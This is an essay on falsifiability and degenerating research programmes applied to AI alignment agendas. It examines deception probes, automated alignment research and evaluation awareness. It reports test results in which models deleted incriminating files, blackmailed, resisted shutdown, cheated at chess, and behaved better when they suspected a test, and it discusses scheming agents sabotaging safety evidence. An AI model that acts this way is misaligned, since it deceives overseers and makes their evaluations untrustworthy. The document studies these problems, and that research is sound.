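# Falsifiability and degenerating research programmes applied to AI alignment agendas

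## What an alignment agenda claims and when it might be given up

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. Most of the difficulty comes from the cases nobody can check. Developers who can check every answer can train the system not to give bad ones, but if it writes millions of lines of code that nobody on the staff can follow, they have to rely on something else. Researchers disagree about what that should be, and much of the field has divided into agendas as a result. An alignment agenda is a sustained line of research into one family of methods, pursued in the hope that those methods will align systems more capable than today's.

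The boundaries between agendas are loose. In its yearly survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, Arb Research divided the work of 2025 into about 70 agendas, grouping papers by similar methods, similar aims, or who leads and who collaborates with whom. Some agendas have a shared plan, like the "circuits" work at the AI company Anthropic. The routine tuning of models at most AI companies also counts as an agenda, though it has no leader and the people doing it hardly think of it as one. Most entries in the survey come with a "theory of change", a few lines on how the work would make AI safer if it succeeded. This statement distinguishes an agenda from a mere topic, and it is the part that can turn out to be wrong.

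### Scalable oversight, interpretability and automated research

Scalable oversight covers methods that let a weaker judge, human or AI, supervise work the judge could not assess unaided. Ordinary training needs a signal that separates good outputs from bad ones. As tasks get harder, according to Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, experts begin to disagree and labels become expensive. Worse, the judge may make systematic errors that a capable model learns to exploit. In debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that true claims are ultimately easier to defend than false ones. In recursive oversight, AI assistants trained on an imperfect signal help people produce a better signal, which then trains better assistants. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model stands in for the human supervisor and trains a stronger model,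 and researchers measure how far the stronger model surpasses the weak one. These methods are meant to keep supervision working after AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

Interpretability tries to explain or predict a model's behaviour from its internal computations. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers, called activations. Some researchers try to work out, component by component, what algorithm the network carries out, and check their account by altering a component and seeing how the output changes. Others have a narrower aim and use a probe, a small classifier that predicts one thing from the activations, such as whether the model is lying. If interpretability works, a developer could tell whether a model behaves well for the right reasons and predict its behaviour in untested situations.

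Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the research intended to align them or their successors. The case for it is mostly about labour. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that learning to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, possibly in very little time, and that human researchers are slow and scarce. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have more or less accepted the idea, and expect to hand safety work to AI too once AI systems can improve themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sketches how the handover might go. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly pursuing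 a hidden objective. People and agents then assemble the evidence that the next generation is safe, with the agents doing a larger share each time. Once the agents outperform humans at every relevant task, they take over primary responsibility for the research. The plan depends on the first generation of agents, because a scheming agent at that stage could sabotage all the later evidence.

### Method, transfer and agenda claims

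Claims of progress on an agenda can differ greatly in size. A method claim is a claim that a technique achieves a stated result on stated models that exist now, such as "this probe detects lies in this model". Kumar (2026) makes one in the preprint *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, after training probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, using answers the models gave when instructed either to be honest or to lie. The best probe at each size scored at least 0.998 on AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a best accuracy of over 90% on other models, but only chance accuracy on the smallest, which had 1.5 billion parameters.

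Claims of this kind specify the model, the data and the score, so other people can repeat the measurement, but they still need careful wording. In 29 to 41% of Kumar's "deceptive" examples, the model had answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. At the two model sizes where Kumar separated out these examples, the probe flagged them just as reliably as the real lies. The probe may therefore be detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

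A transfer claim says that what works on tested models will work on more capable ones or in untested conditions, such as "it will still do so in a stronger model". Kumar's probes did badly in untested conditions. When the models answered in new styles, including pirate talk and mock Shakespeare, the 27-billion-parameter model's probe fell to chance. Kumar then trained new probes with four of the eight styles included, and detection on the other four recovered to about 0.98. Changing the kind of deception reduced performance more. At the largest model size, a probe trained on instructed lies about facts scored 0.147 on cases where the model's statement contradicted its own estimated belief, so it mostly ranked them backwards. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a benchmark called Liars' Bench, on which existing detectors also systematically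 miss some types of lie, especially those that cannot be identified from the transcript alone.

Kumar trained new probes for each model size, so none of this tests whether a probe transfers from a weaker model to a stronger one, which is the transfer alignment most needs. Testing for strategic deception, the most worrying behaviour, may not yet be possible. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind point out that such a test requires examples that someone can confidently label as strategic deception, and they argue that researchers lack them. A model told to act as a liar may only be playing a role, and one trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned an automatic response to the name. So the claim that lie probes will catch a scheming AI has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

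An agenda claim is a claim that a line of research will give developers what they need to make advanced AI safe by the time they need it. It includes the transfer claims and also requires that the methods cover enough of the ways a system can go wrong and that developers use them, all before the dangerous system arrives.

Some arithmetic shows how little a good experiment may do for a claim of that size. Take an agenda that rests on a single method, and let M stand for "the method works now", T for "it transfers" and D for "it is sufficient and arrives in time". Then

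P(agenda succeeds) = P(M) × P(T given M) × P(D given M and T).

With invented values of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.25, the product is 0.04. If an experiment settles the first question, so that P(M) becomes 1, the product rises to 0.05. Further evidence for M can't raise it any higher unless that evidence also bears on T or D. The same structure protects agendas from negative results, because most agendas contain many methods, and when one probe fails, researchers can try the next.

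A real case runs through all three levels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training with two small open models, one as teacher and one as pupil. The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(pupil's result − teacher's result) ÷ (pupil's best possible result − teacher's result).

A pupil no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches its full potential scores 1. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. The method claim is that the nine copies reached 0.97 after five further days, at a cost of about $18,000.

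The transfer results were mixed. On tasks that had played no part in its discovery, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best made coding performance worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company suspects limits of the trial, which used a simple scoring method and tested a single idea, so a sceptic should not put too much weight on this failure either. On the agenda claim, Anthropic says outright that the result does not show AI models to be general-purpose alignment scientists, because it had picked a problem with one objective score and most alignment problems have no such score. Even if the 0.97 is entirely sound, it does little to settle whether AI systems can align their successors. Anthropic's August 2026 follow-up, *Automated researchers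 mitigate alignment failures*, calls its results "early positive signals" but notes that the tests are proxies for real-world misalignment and that nobody checked whether the gains survive extensive further training.

### Why the question of stopping arises

Knowing when to give up an agenda matters because agendas compete for a small number of people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering the internals of models, 2 to 20 on weak-to-strong training, and three on a mathematical programme called the learning-theoretic agenda. Arb's figures are rough guesses by non-specialists who spent around two hours on each entry, and the two sources clearly define the field differently,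 since Arb counts more than 500 people in the routine tuning of models alone. On either count, having a hundred researchers on a line of work that is going nowhere would be a serious loss to the other agendas.

Time may also be short. Other sciences can usually recover from a long-lived mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light to travel through. Physicists had some reason to think that a wave needs a medium, and they abandoned the aether only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Nobody came to harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment has no safe equivalent. Researchers cannot put a powerful system in a position to do serious damage just to see whether it does. They have to judge it by proxies such as honesty tests, probes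 and experiments on weaker models, and if they judge too generously, a developer may deploy the system before anyone finds the mistake. How soon such a system might arrive is disputed, but anyone who thinks it could be soon has a reason to ask now which agendas will be ready.

It is also unclear who should decide when to give up an agenda. The people who understand a method best have usually spent years on it, and their reputations and salaries may depend on it. But they also know better than any outsider which failures a month's work would fix, so their opinion can't simply be discounted. Arb Research, surveying agendas from the outside, found technical critiques "somewhat rare", and for most of the agendas with little or nothing to show that year, it asked people from those agendas whether it had missed anything. Its survey lists dead agendas in a "Graveyard", but the criterion is inactivity,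 so a promising idea can end up there because its funding ran out, while a hopeless one can stay out as long as somebody keeps publishing. Bowkis and colleagues go further and list the choice between research directions among the tasks that lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

### Explaining and building

Philosophers of science have long asked when scientists should abandon a failing idea, but they wrote mainly about theories, which aim to explain something, whereas an alignment agenda aims to build something. A theory of planetary motion is true or false whatever astronomers do next, but an agenda's success depends partly on how many people work on it and how well. Its defenders can therefore respond to any failure by saying that it hasn't succeeded yet. Sometimes they will be right, since inventors failed at powered flight for decades before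 it worked. A tool can also be useful without a true theory behind it. For example, a probe could catch every lie by tracking some side effect of lying, for as long as the side effect lasted. It can even make sense to drop an agenda whose central idea is correct because another would reach the same goal sooner, though that would be no reason to reject a true theory.

The two aims overlap because agendas rest on explanatory claims, such as that deception leaves a readable trace in a model's activations or that truth has an advantage in debate. Researchers can test these claims as they would any theory. Kumar tested the idea that a model represents deception along a single direction in its activations. Before collecting data, Kumar predicted that if this were right, a probe trained on one kind of deception would score at least 0.90 on the others. The prediction failed at all four model sizes.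 This counts against one explanation of how models represent deception, but someone might still build a good lie detector based on a different one.

Three ideas from the study of science apply to such cases, with some adjustment for the difference between explaining something and building it. Karl Popper required a claim to rule out at least one possible observation, so that something could show it to be false. Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes rather than single claims, asking whether each new version predicts something new that comes true or is only adjusted to fit the last failure. Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data, which makes it harder for researchers to choose the standard of success after seeing the result.

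## Popper's falsifiability and which alignment claims meet it

Popper's criterion grew out of a comparison he made in Vienna in 1919. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler. The case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, but Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child. When Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", Popper replied that with this new case it had presumably become thousand-and-one-fold. According to the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child both feel inferior. The first needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt the rescue. Adler's admirers took this constant fit as evidence, but Popper thought it worth very little, because he could imagine no behaviour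 that the theory would not fit.

Popper's example of a scientific theory was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that the sun bends starlight, so that stars close to the sun should look slightly displaced. Astronomers could check this by photographing the same stars during an eclipse and again at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the shift, but the prediction was risky because a clear absence of the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it forbids some possible observation, and that the more it forbids, the better. A favourable result supports the theory only if the test could have gone against it. In a footnote he added that people must agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation, and he asked whether psychoanalysts had ever done this for psychoanalysis itself, as opposed to a single diagnosis. Alignment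 researchers face a similar question, since they can easily say what would show that a particular probe doesn't work but would find it much harder to say what would show that about interpretability as a whole.

Method claims easily meet the criterion. For example, "this probe scores at least 0.99 on these data" is false if the probe scores any lower. Transfer claims can meet it too, if they are bold enough. "This training method helps on every larger model" is false if there is even one larger model on which the method doesn't help. Anthropic's unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 would count against that claim, unless one blames the way the company ran the trial. Agenda claims are harder to test, partly because of their logical form.

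### Claims that a technique exists

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper bases his falsifiability criterion on an asymmetry. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan proves that they aren't. This inference is called modus tollens. If theory T implies P, and P is false, then T is false.

The asymmetry is reversed for claims that something exists. One black swan proves that black swans exist, but no finite search proves that they don't, because there may be one where nobody has looked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns. In *Between Analytic and Empirical*, the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins supposes that a mermaid exists somewhere in a region. Someone who can search the whole region will find her with probability 1, and someone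 who can search only a random tenth of it will find her with probability 0.1. The chance shrinks as the region grows, and if the region has no limits, the claim gives a searcher no reason to expect to find her.

"Some technique will align advanced AI" is a claim of this kind. It names no technique and no date, so after any number of failures the next attempt might still work. Even a disaster would not refute the claim that such a technique exists, since researchers might not have found it in time. Watkins gives a close parallel from medicine. A researcher who looks for a cure and fails may have refuted the claim that three years of hard work would find one, but not the claim that a cure exists. He calls the belief in a cure, with no time limit on finding it, metaphysical, though he allows that the pig-headedness it produces is sometimes better for science than giving up.

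The alignment claim is refutable only if someone adds a method, a deadline and a test of success. With invented figures, it might read: "By the end of 2028, probes trained on one generation of a company's models will catch at least 95% of the known lies told by the next generation, while flagging at most 1% of honest answers." Anyone with access to the models could check this on 1 January 2029. But a failure would refute only the claim about those probes and that date, and believers in interpretability could propose better probes or a later year. Agenda claims do contain a deadline, which is when developers will need the method, but nobody knows when that will be, so the deadline shifts whenever forecasts of advanced AI change.

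A related claim is that every alignment failure has a fix. It has the same form as "every substance is soluble in some solvent", an example Watkins takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. Each new solvent supports that statement, but a substance that resists everything in the laboratory does not count against it, because someone may find its solvent later. Alignment researchers could likewise publish sound fixes for years without ever testing the general claim. Watkins's remedy is to specify where to look. "Everybody has a mother" is testable if it means that an umbilical cord once joined each person to their mother, because one can trace a life back to its beginning and check. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" cannot be tested this way because it does not specify where to look.

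A good theory can guide a search. Chemists searched in vain for element 72, now called hafnium, until Niels Bohr's theory predicted several of its properties. Similarly, an alignment agenda with an explanation of why its method should work is easier to test than one that relies on trial and error, because the explanation rules out some results. Kumar's failed prediction about lie probes came from such an explanation.

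### Failure rates and the 30,000 trials

Many claims that matter for safety are about frequencies, such as "the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000". One failure does not refute this claim, since a system that meets this bound can still fail. Buchholz and Raidl (2022), in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that probabilistic hypotheses are not universal statements, so Popper's falsification does not directly extend to them. They become testable with a rejection rule that fixes the number of trials and how many failures will count as a refutation.

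Suppose a developer wants to show that the claim is true. The developer then has to reject the rival claim that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or higher. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

A developer can claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 if the system gets through about 30,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three; the exact number is 29,956. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial.

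Good systems will often fail to produce this result. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing the trials without a failure. Refuting the developer's claim also takes strong evidence. A system exactly at the limit would produce seven or more failures in 30,000 trials about 3% of the time, so rejecting the claim at the 5% level requires at least seven failures. A result of one to six failures is inconclusive.

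The developer also has to decide how many trials to run and how many failures to allow before the trials begin. A plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials for the same confidence. A developer who plans for 30,000, sees one failure and only then extends the run to 47,000 would pass a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

All these figures assume that the trials match the conditions in which people will use the system. Suppose the tests leave out 1% of real situations, and the system fails in a tenth of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Yet the system could pass 30 million trials, because none of them would cover the situations left out. Kumar's nearly perfect lie probe, which failed on pirate talk, shows how much failure rates can differ between conditions.

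The trials must also be independent. Rewording each of 300 scenarios 100 times gives a tester 30,000 prompts. But if all versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, they amount to 300 trials and support only a failure rate below 1 in 100. Evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, could weaken the evidence further. If a model detects every test and behaves well in each, no number of tests shows how it behaves the rest of the time.

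### Claims about what would otherwise have happened

Some claims compare the world with an alternative that nobody can observe. For example, researchers often justify their work by saying that AI would be more dangerous without it. *What just happened?* by Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, discusses one such justification, which rests on the idea of an "overhang". If developers build a system with few resources, they may later be able to scale it up very quickly, and its abilities could jump before anyone is ready. Some people in the field concluded that pushing AI forward early was safer, because it would use up the overhang and slow later progress. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also worked at OpenAI, argued that more investment in language-model agents now would "significantly slow down progress later".

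A defender of the "compute overhang" argument, which concerns slack in computing hardware, can maintain it even if progress speeds up. Ngo cites an estimate that AI investment made up 39% of real economic growth in the United States in the first nine months of 2025, which does not look like a slowdown. The defender can reply that the later surge would have been steeper without the early push. Ngo writes that the argument therefore remains in some sense unfalsifiable, "because we can always construct counterfactuals which are worse than our current situation".

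Medical researchers test counterfactual claims by giving some patients a drug and others none, but AI has only one history. Parts of a counterfactual claim may still be testable. Christiano argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. That method uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training. Ngo replied that, in an OpenAI study, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with such feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model, which by his reading had learned from examples alone. Other laboratories could repeat that comparison. It gives evidence of how much the feedback improved the product, but it can't show whether the world would have been safer without ChatGPT.

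Ngo's main objection to the overhang argument is that its supporters hold inconsistent beliefs. The argument needs some input to AI progress to stay scarce while the others grow. But people in the field found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit progress. Hardware was the strongest candidate, but many of them, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI systems will rapidly improve their own software without more hardware. In that case, using up the hardware slack early would not have improved safety. Ngo doesn't expect this to happen, and a defender who also doubts it can keep the overhang argument. But his objection is a good one against anyone who does believe it, even though no observation could refute the overhang claim itself.

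### The charge of pseudoscience

Some outsiders to alignment with a background in AI research suspect that the whole field is pseudoscience. They complain that its writers leave basic concepts undefined, including the AI systems under discussion, and start from unrealistic premises about how such systems would work. They say that mathematical notation makes vague ideas look precise, and that the writers reach the conclusions they wanted by mixing mathematics with loose argument. They also ask what could show such work to be wrong.

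One reply is that a counterexample can refute conceptual and mathematical work without any experiment. Suppose someone proposes a formula for an AI's goals that is supposed to make it accept being switched off. A critic can refute the proposal by describing a single case in which an AI following the formula would do better by disabling the switch. The reply is sound, but it applies only to proposals definite enough to have counterexamples, and critics complain that much of the writing is too vague for that. Surviving attempts to find a counterexample also doesn't make a formula empirical in Popper's sense. Finding out whether it describes any real AI system takes observation.

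Defenders also say that young fields always start with vague terms, and Popper's view supports them. He thought that nearly all scientific theories began as myths, and that an untestable idea could still be meaningful and important. He traces the theory that the moon causes the tides back to astrology, and suggests that Galileo rejected it for that reason. In alignment, too, a loose idea has become more exact. People used to argue by analogy that an AI trained for one goal might come to pursue another, as humans have goals that depart from what evolution selected for. The paper *Risks from Learned Optimization* later gave the argument more careful definitions and spelled out more of its steps. Other vague ideas may also become more exact, but they shouldn't get credit for that until they do.

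The boldest reply is that the field cannot wait for the tests that would make it scientific in Popper's sense, because alignment research will have succeeded or failed by the time anyone can observe a superintelligent AI. That is a reason to do the work without decisive tests, but not to have more confidence in the results, since on Popper's account evidence can support a theory only if the theory has risked refutation.

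Many alignment researchers run experiments on existing models and publish scores that others can check, so the charge of unfalsifiability is too broad for the whole field. It applies more to work in which researchers rely on private jargon, don't connect their claims to established theory and never say what would count against them. Popper called it "a typical soothsayer's trick" to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail, though a sincere researcher can do this by accident.

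### Untestable does not mean false

People also use Popper to dismiss warnings about AI. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström coined the word "vulgopopperian" for someone who knows a little Popper and is fond of the swan example. Given two competing hypotheses, this person finds some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes, and assumes the other is true until someone proves the first.

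Häggström's example is a seminar in Gothenburg at which two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, criticised his concern about superintelligent machines. The competing hypotheses were that human technology will be able to produce such a machine by 2100 and that it won't, except perhaps by extreme luck. As Häggström tells it, the speakers treated superintelligence like the black swan and assumed that it was out of reach until somebody built it. They dismissed the evidence on the other side as "mere logical possibility". For instance, they rejected Ray Kurzweil's proposal to scan the human brain and copy its structures to faster hardware after mentioning one potential complication. This is only Häggström's side of the dispute, but the mistake he describes is easy to recognise.

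Häggström answers this argument by imagining an opponent who reverses it. The opponent says that if superintelligence is unattainable, there must be some provable obstacle, and that until someone demonstrates it, everyone should assume superintelligence is coming. Häggström thinks both positions are arbitrary and that the reasonable course is to apply the same burden of proof to both hypotheses.

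Popper's text supports Häggström. Popper wrote that falsifiability was never meant to settle whether a theory is true or acceptable, so showing that a warning is untestable does not show that its denial is true, or even likely. The same applies when critics call pessimism about alignment unfalsifiable. In Häggström's example, both hypotheses name a date, and observation could refute either. A working superintelligence would refute the first on the day it appeared, while the second might stand until 2100. This difference in timing does not make either hypothesis more probable.

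In a later exchange, Dubhashi compared the AI worry to the fear that a particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the world. He saw no need to take either possibility into account. Häggström replied that people can set the collider worry aside because physicists examined it, and Giddings and Mangano gave strong arguments that the probability was small. He said nobody had done the equivalent for AI.

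## How a test result can be explained away

A claim can forbid a definite observation and still survive when that observation turns up, because no theory makes a prediction by itself. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906. To get from a theory to something observable, a scientist also needs auxiliary assumptions, for example that the instruments work and that nothing else is disturbing the measurement. If T is the theory, A₁ to Aₙ are the auxiliary assumptions and P is the prediction, a failed prediction supports only this inference:

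(T and A₁ and … and Aₙ) implies P. P is false. Therefore at least one of T, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

Nothing in the logic picks out the false one, so a scientist who wants to keep T can always blame an assumption.

The astronomers explained away a result after the 1919 eclipse that so impressed Popper. One of their telescopes, in Brazil, gave only about half the shift that Einstein predicted, which was close to what Newton's theory implied. They discounted this result because the images were out of focus, which they blamed on the sun's heat distorting the mirror that fed light to the telescope. That was a reasonable suspicion, but someone defending a false theory could have given the same explanation.

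Scientists protect theories in this way so often that Imre Lakatos thought the history of science counted against a simple reading of Popper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that this reading implies too many scientists were irrational, because they kept theories they should have recognised as refuted. Lakatos called the assumptions they changed instead the "protective belt".

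### The main assumption behind a safety test

Suppose a developer gives a model a chance to gain something by deceiving its user, and predicts that it won't. The full inference is roughly this:

If the model is aligned (T), behaves in the test as it would elsewhere (A₁), and the grader judges its behaviour correctly (A₂), then the grader will find no misaligned behaviour (P).

If the grader finds misbehaviour, a defender of the model can keep T and give up A₁ by saying that the model would never do such a thing outside this peculiar scenario. Interpreting a good result also depends on A₁. A pass is evidence for T only if a misaligned model would probably have failed, and a misaligned model that recognised the test might pass it easily.

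Evaluation awareness directly threatens A₁, and better test design can only partly remove the threat. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many risks worth testing for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to give today's models. A model that knows how people normally use it could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

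### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried to measure how much this matters for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something bad. In one, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's techniques with students. Emails show that a compliance scan may soon expose this, and that a maintenance window would let the assistant delete the files without leaving a log. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the bad action in about 11% of the scenarios, and Sonnet 4.5 took it in none. But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote that it might be in a test.

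Even without that complication, zero failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of three. The scenarios also closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training, so the result may not hold for less familiar ones.

To suppress the awareness, the researchers first looked for directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent the idea that a situation is fake. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that people can roughly label, such as "fake or suspicious content". Four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers subtracted the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario". They then pushed the model's activations the opposite way while it worked through each honeypot. Suppressing any one of these directions made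 the model mention testing less often. With some directions, the model also began to misbehave, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. For most, the rate was between 1 and 5%, or zero.

Perhaps any hard enough push makes a model misbehave. To check, the researchers pushed along ten random features at the same strength as the labelled ones, and the model never took a bad action. This is a good but incomplete control. The directions from prompt pairs varied in strength, and the researchers had tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest effect that left the model coherent. Anthropic also cannot rule out that some directions mix awareness with ethics, so suppressing one also suppresses the other. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the altered model deleted them without reasoning aloud about it, which is unusual for a misbehaving model, and the push may have damaged its reasoning.

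Results on other tests varied. On 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing every time and never misbehaved, but suppression produced one or a few bad actions. On a set about financial crimes, it mentioned testing only 10% of the time, and suppression produced no bad actions. An earlier snapshot reacted more strongly to suppression and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that awareness explained part of the model's improvement and that the rest was genuine. That seems fair, since even the final model's worst result, 8 to 9%, was below Sonnet 4's 11%.

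Anthropic also has evidence from a separate set of audits that did not involve altering the model. One AI model invented scenarios for another, and a filter rejected those with obvious signs of testing. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and raised misaligned behaviour by about 5%, a small change in the direction that the awareness explanation predicts. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, notes that the model also improved in tests that it could not have told apart from ordinary use. If awareness were the whole explanation, the model should not have improved in those tests.

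A model can behave better under test without trying to deceive anyone. Anthropic found no sign that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggests that recognising a test may just bring its ethical principles to mind. When Anthropic suppressed its awareness of being tested, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue goals of its own. Whatever the model's intent, if it behaves well because the situation looks like a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in situations that don't.

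### What models say and what they represent

Outside testers also found that Sonnet 4.5 often mentioned being tested. In findings included in Anthropic's system card, the UK AI Security Institute reported unprompted mentions in 16.6% of outputs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, both earlier models. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, counted unambiguous mentions in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found less deception in Sonnet 4.5 than in other models but said it could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested was part of the reason. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported a training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

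Such percentages depend heavily on the test, ranging from 10% to 100% for Sonnet 4.5. They also measure how often a model mentions testing, not how well it can recognise a test. When the Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 directly to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as its predecessors. Earlier models may therefore have been able to recognise tests without saying so.

Measurements suggest that a model's silence about being tested is poor evidence that it is unaware of the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and tested whether it could tell real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the probe's AUROC was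 above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing. Yet a separate AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the benchmark questions.

The probe's score for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention testing in its answer. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no better than a random direction's. This is only moderate evidence about awareness, because real chats and benchmark questions differ in style and topic, and a probe can pick up those differences too. But a tester who discards the answers that mention a test and trusts the rest may be keeping many in which the model recognised the test without saying so.

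Some evaluators have responded by refusing to count good results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model too often mentioned being tested. Anthropic made a similar decision in its report on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, which the developer Simon Willison quotes. The company did not publish its full results on three families of scenarios about blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model had recognised them as tests and the results might not show how it would behave in real emergencies. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more than earlier models did, though with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

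### Bad behaviour as an artefact

People who doubt the dangers can explain away results just as easily. When a model blackmails someone in a test, they can say that the scenario left it little else to do. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who work at the UK AI Security Institute and are hardly hostile to safety research, make the most careful version of this objection in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compare studies of AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Nim seemed to sign appropriately until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed the recordings and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs repeatedly demanding an orange, had no grammar. People who believed the apes had learned language had never said what the signing would look like if the animals were only begging for treats.

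Summerfield and colleagues find the same gap in work on scheming. In the best-known blackmail test, a model playing a company's assistant discovers an employee's affair. The researchers who wrote the scenario say it ruled out other ways of reaching the model's goal and put the model under strong pressure. Such a test shows what a model can do, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. In other tests, researchers tell a model both to finish its task at all costs and to shut itself down, then report that it "resists shutdown" when it wavers. Summerfield and colleagues propose a harmless equivalent, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers just as much. If it does, conflicting instructions explain the behaviour without assuming that the model wants to survive.

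They also criticise some of the grading. One study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as possible cheating because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might simply have played badly. This challenges A₂ in the inference above. Summerfield and colleagues still accept the study's main finding about OpenAI's model o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

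Researchers who build extreme scenarios can partly answer the objection that their tests are artificial. If someone claims that a model never blackmails anyone, one case of blackmail refutes the claim, however artificial the setting. Anthropic describes its blackmail tests as stress tests and says it has never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in real use. But a single case does not support estimates of how likely a model is to misbehave, which require control conditions.

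Evaluation awareness can explain bad results too. Anthropic suspects that earlier models may have recognised its tests as fiction and played along. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, propose that models sometimes misbehave because they have picked up that safety researchers find misbehaviour interesting. They argue that a scheming model should behave well when it suspects a test. Yet when they told models that they were talking to real users, the models still classed between 15 and 55% of the interactions as tests, and more of them when the text read as if an AI researcher had written it. So models could suspect a test even in the "deployment" half of an experiment, where they behave worse.

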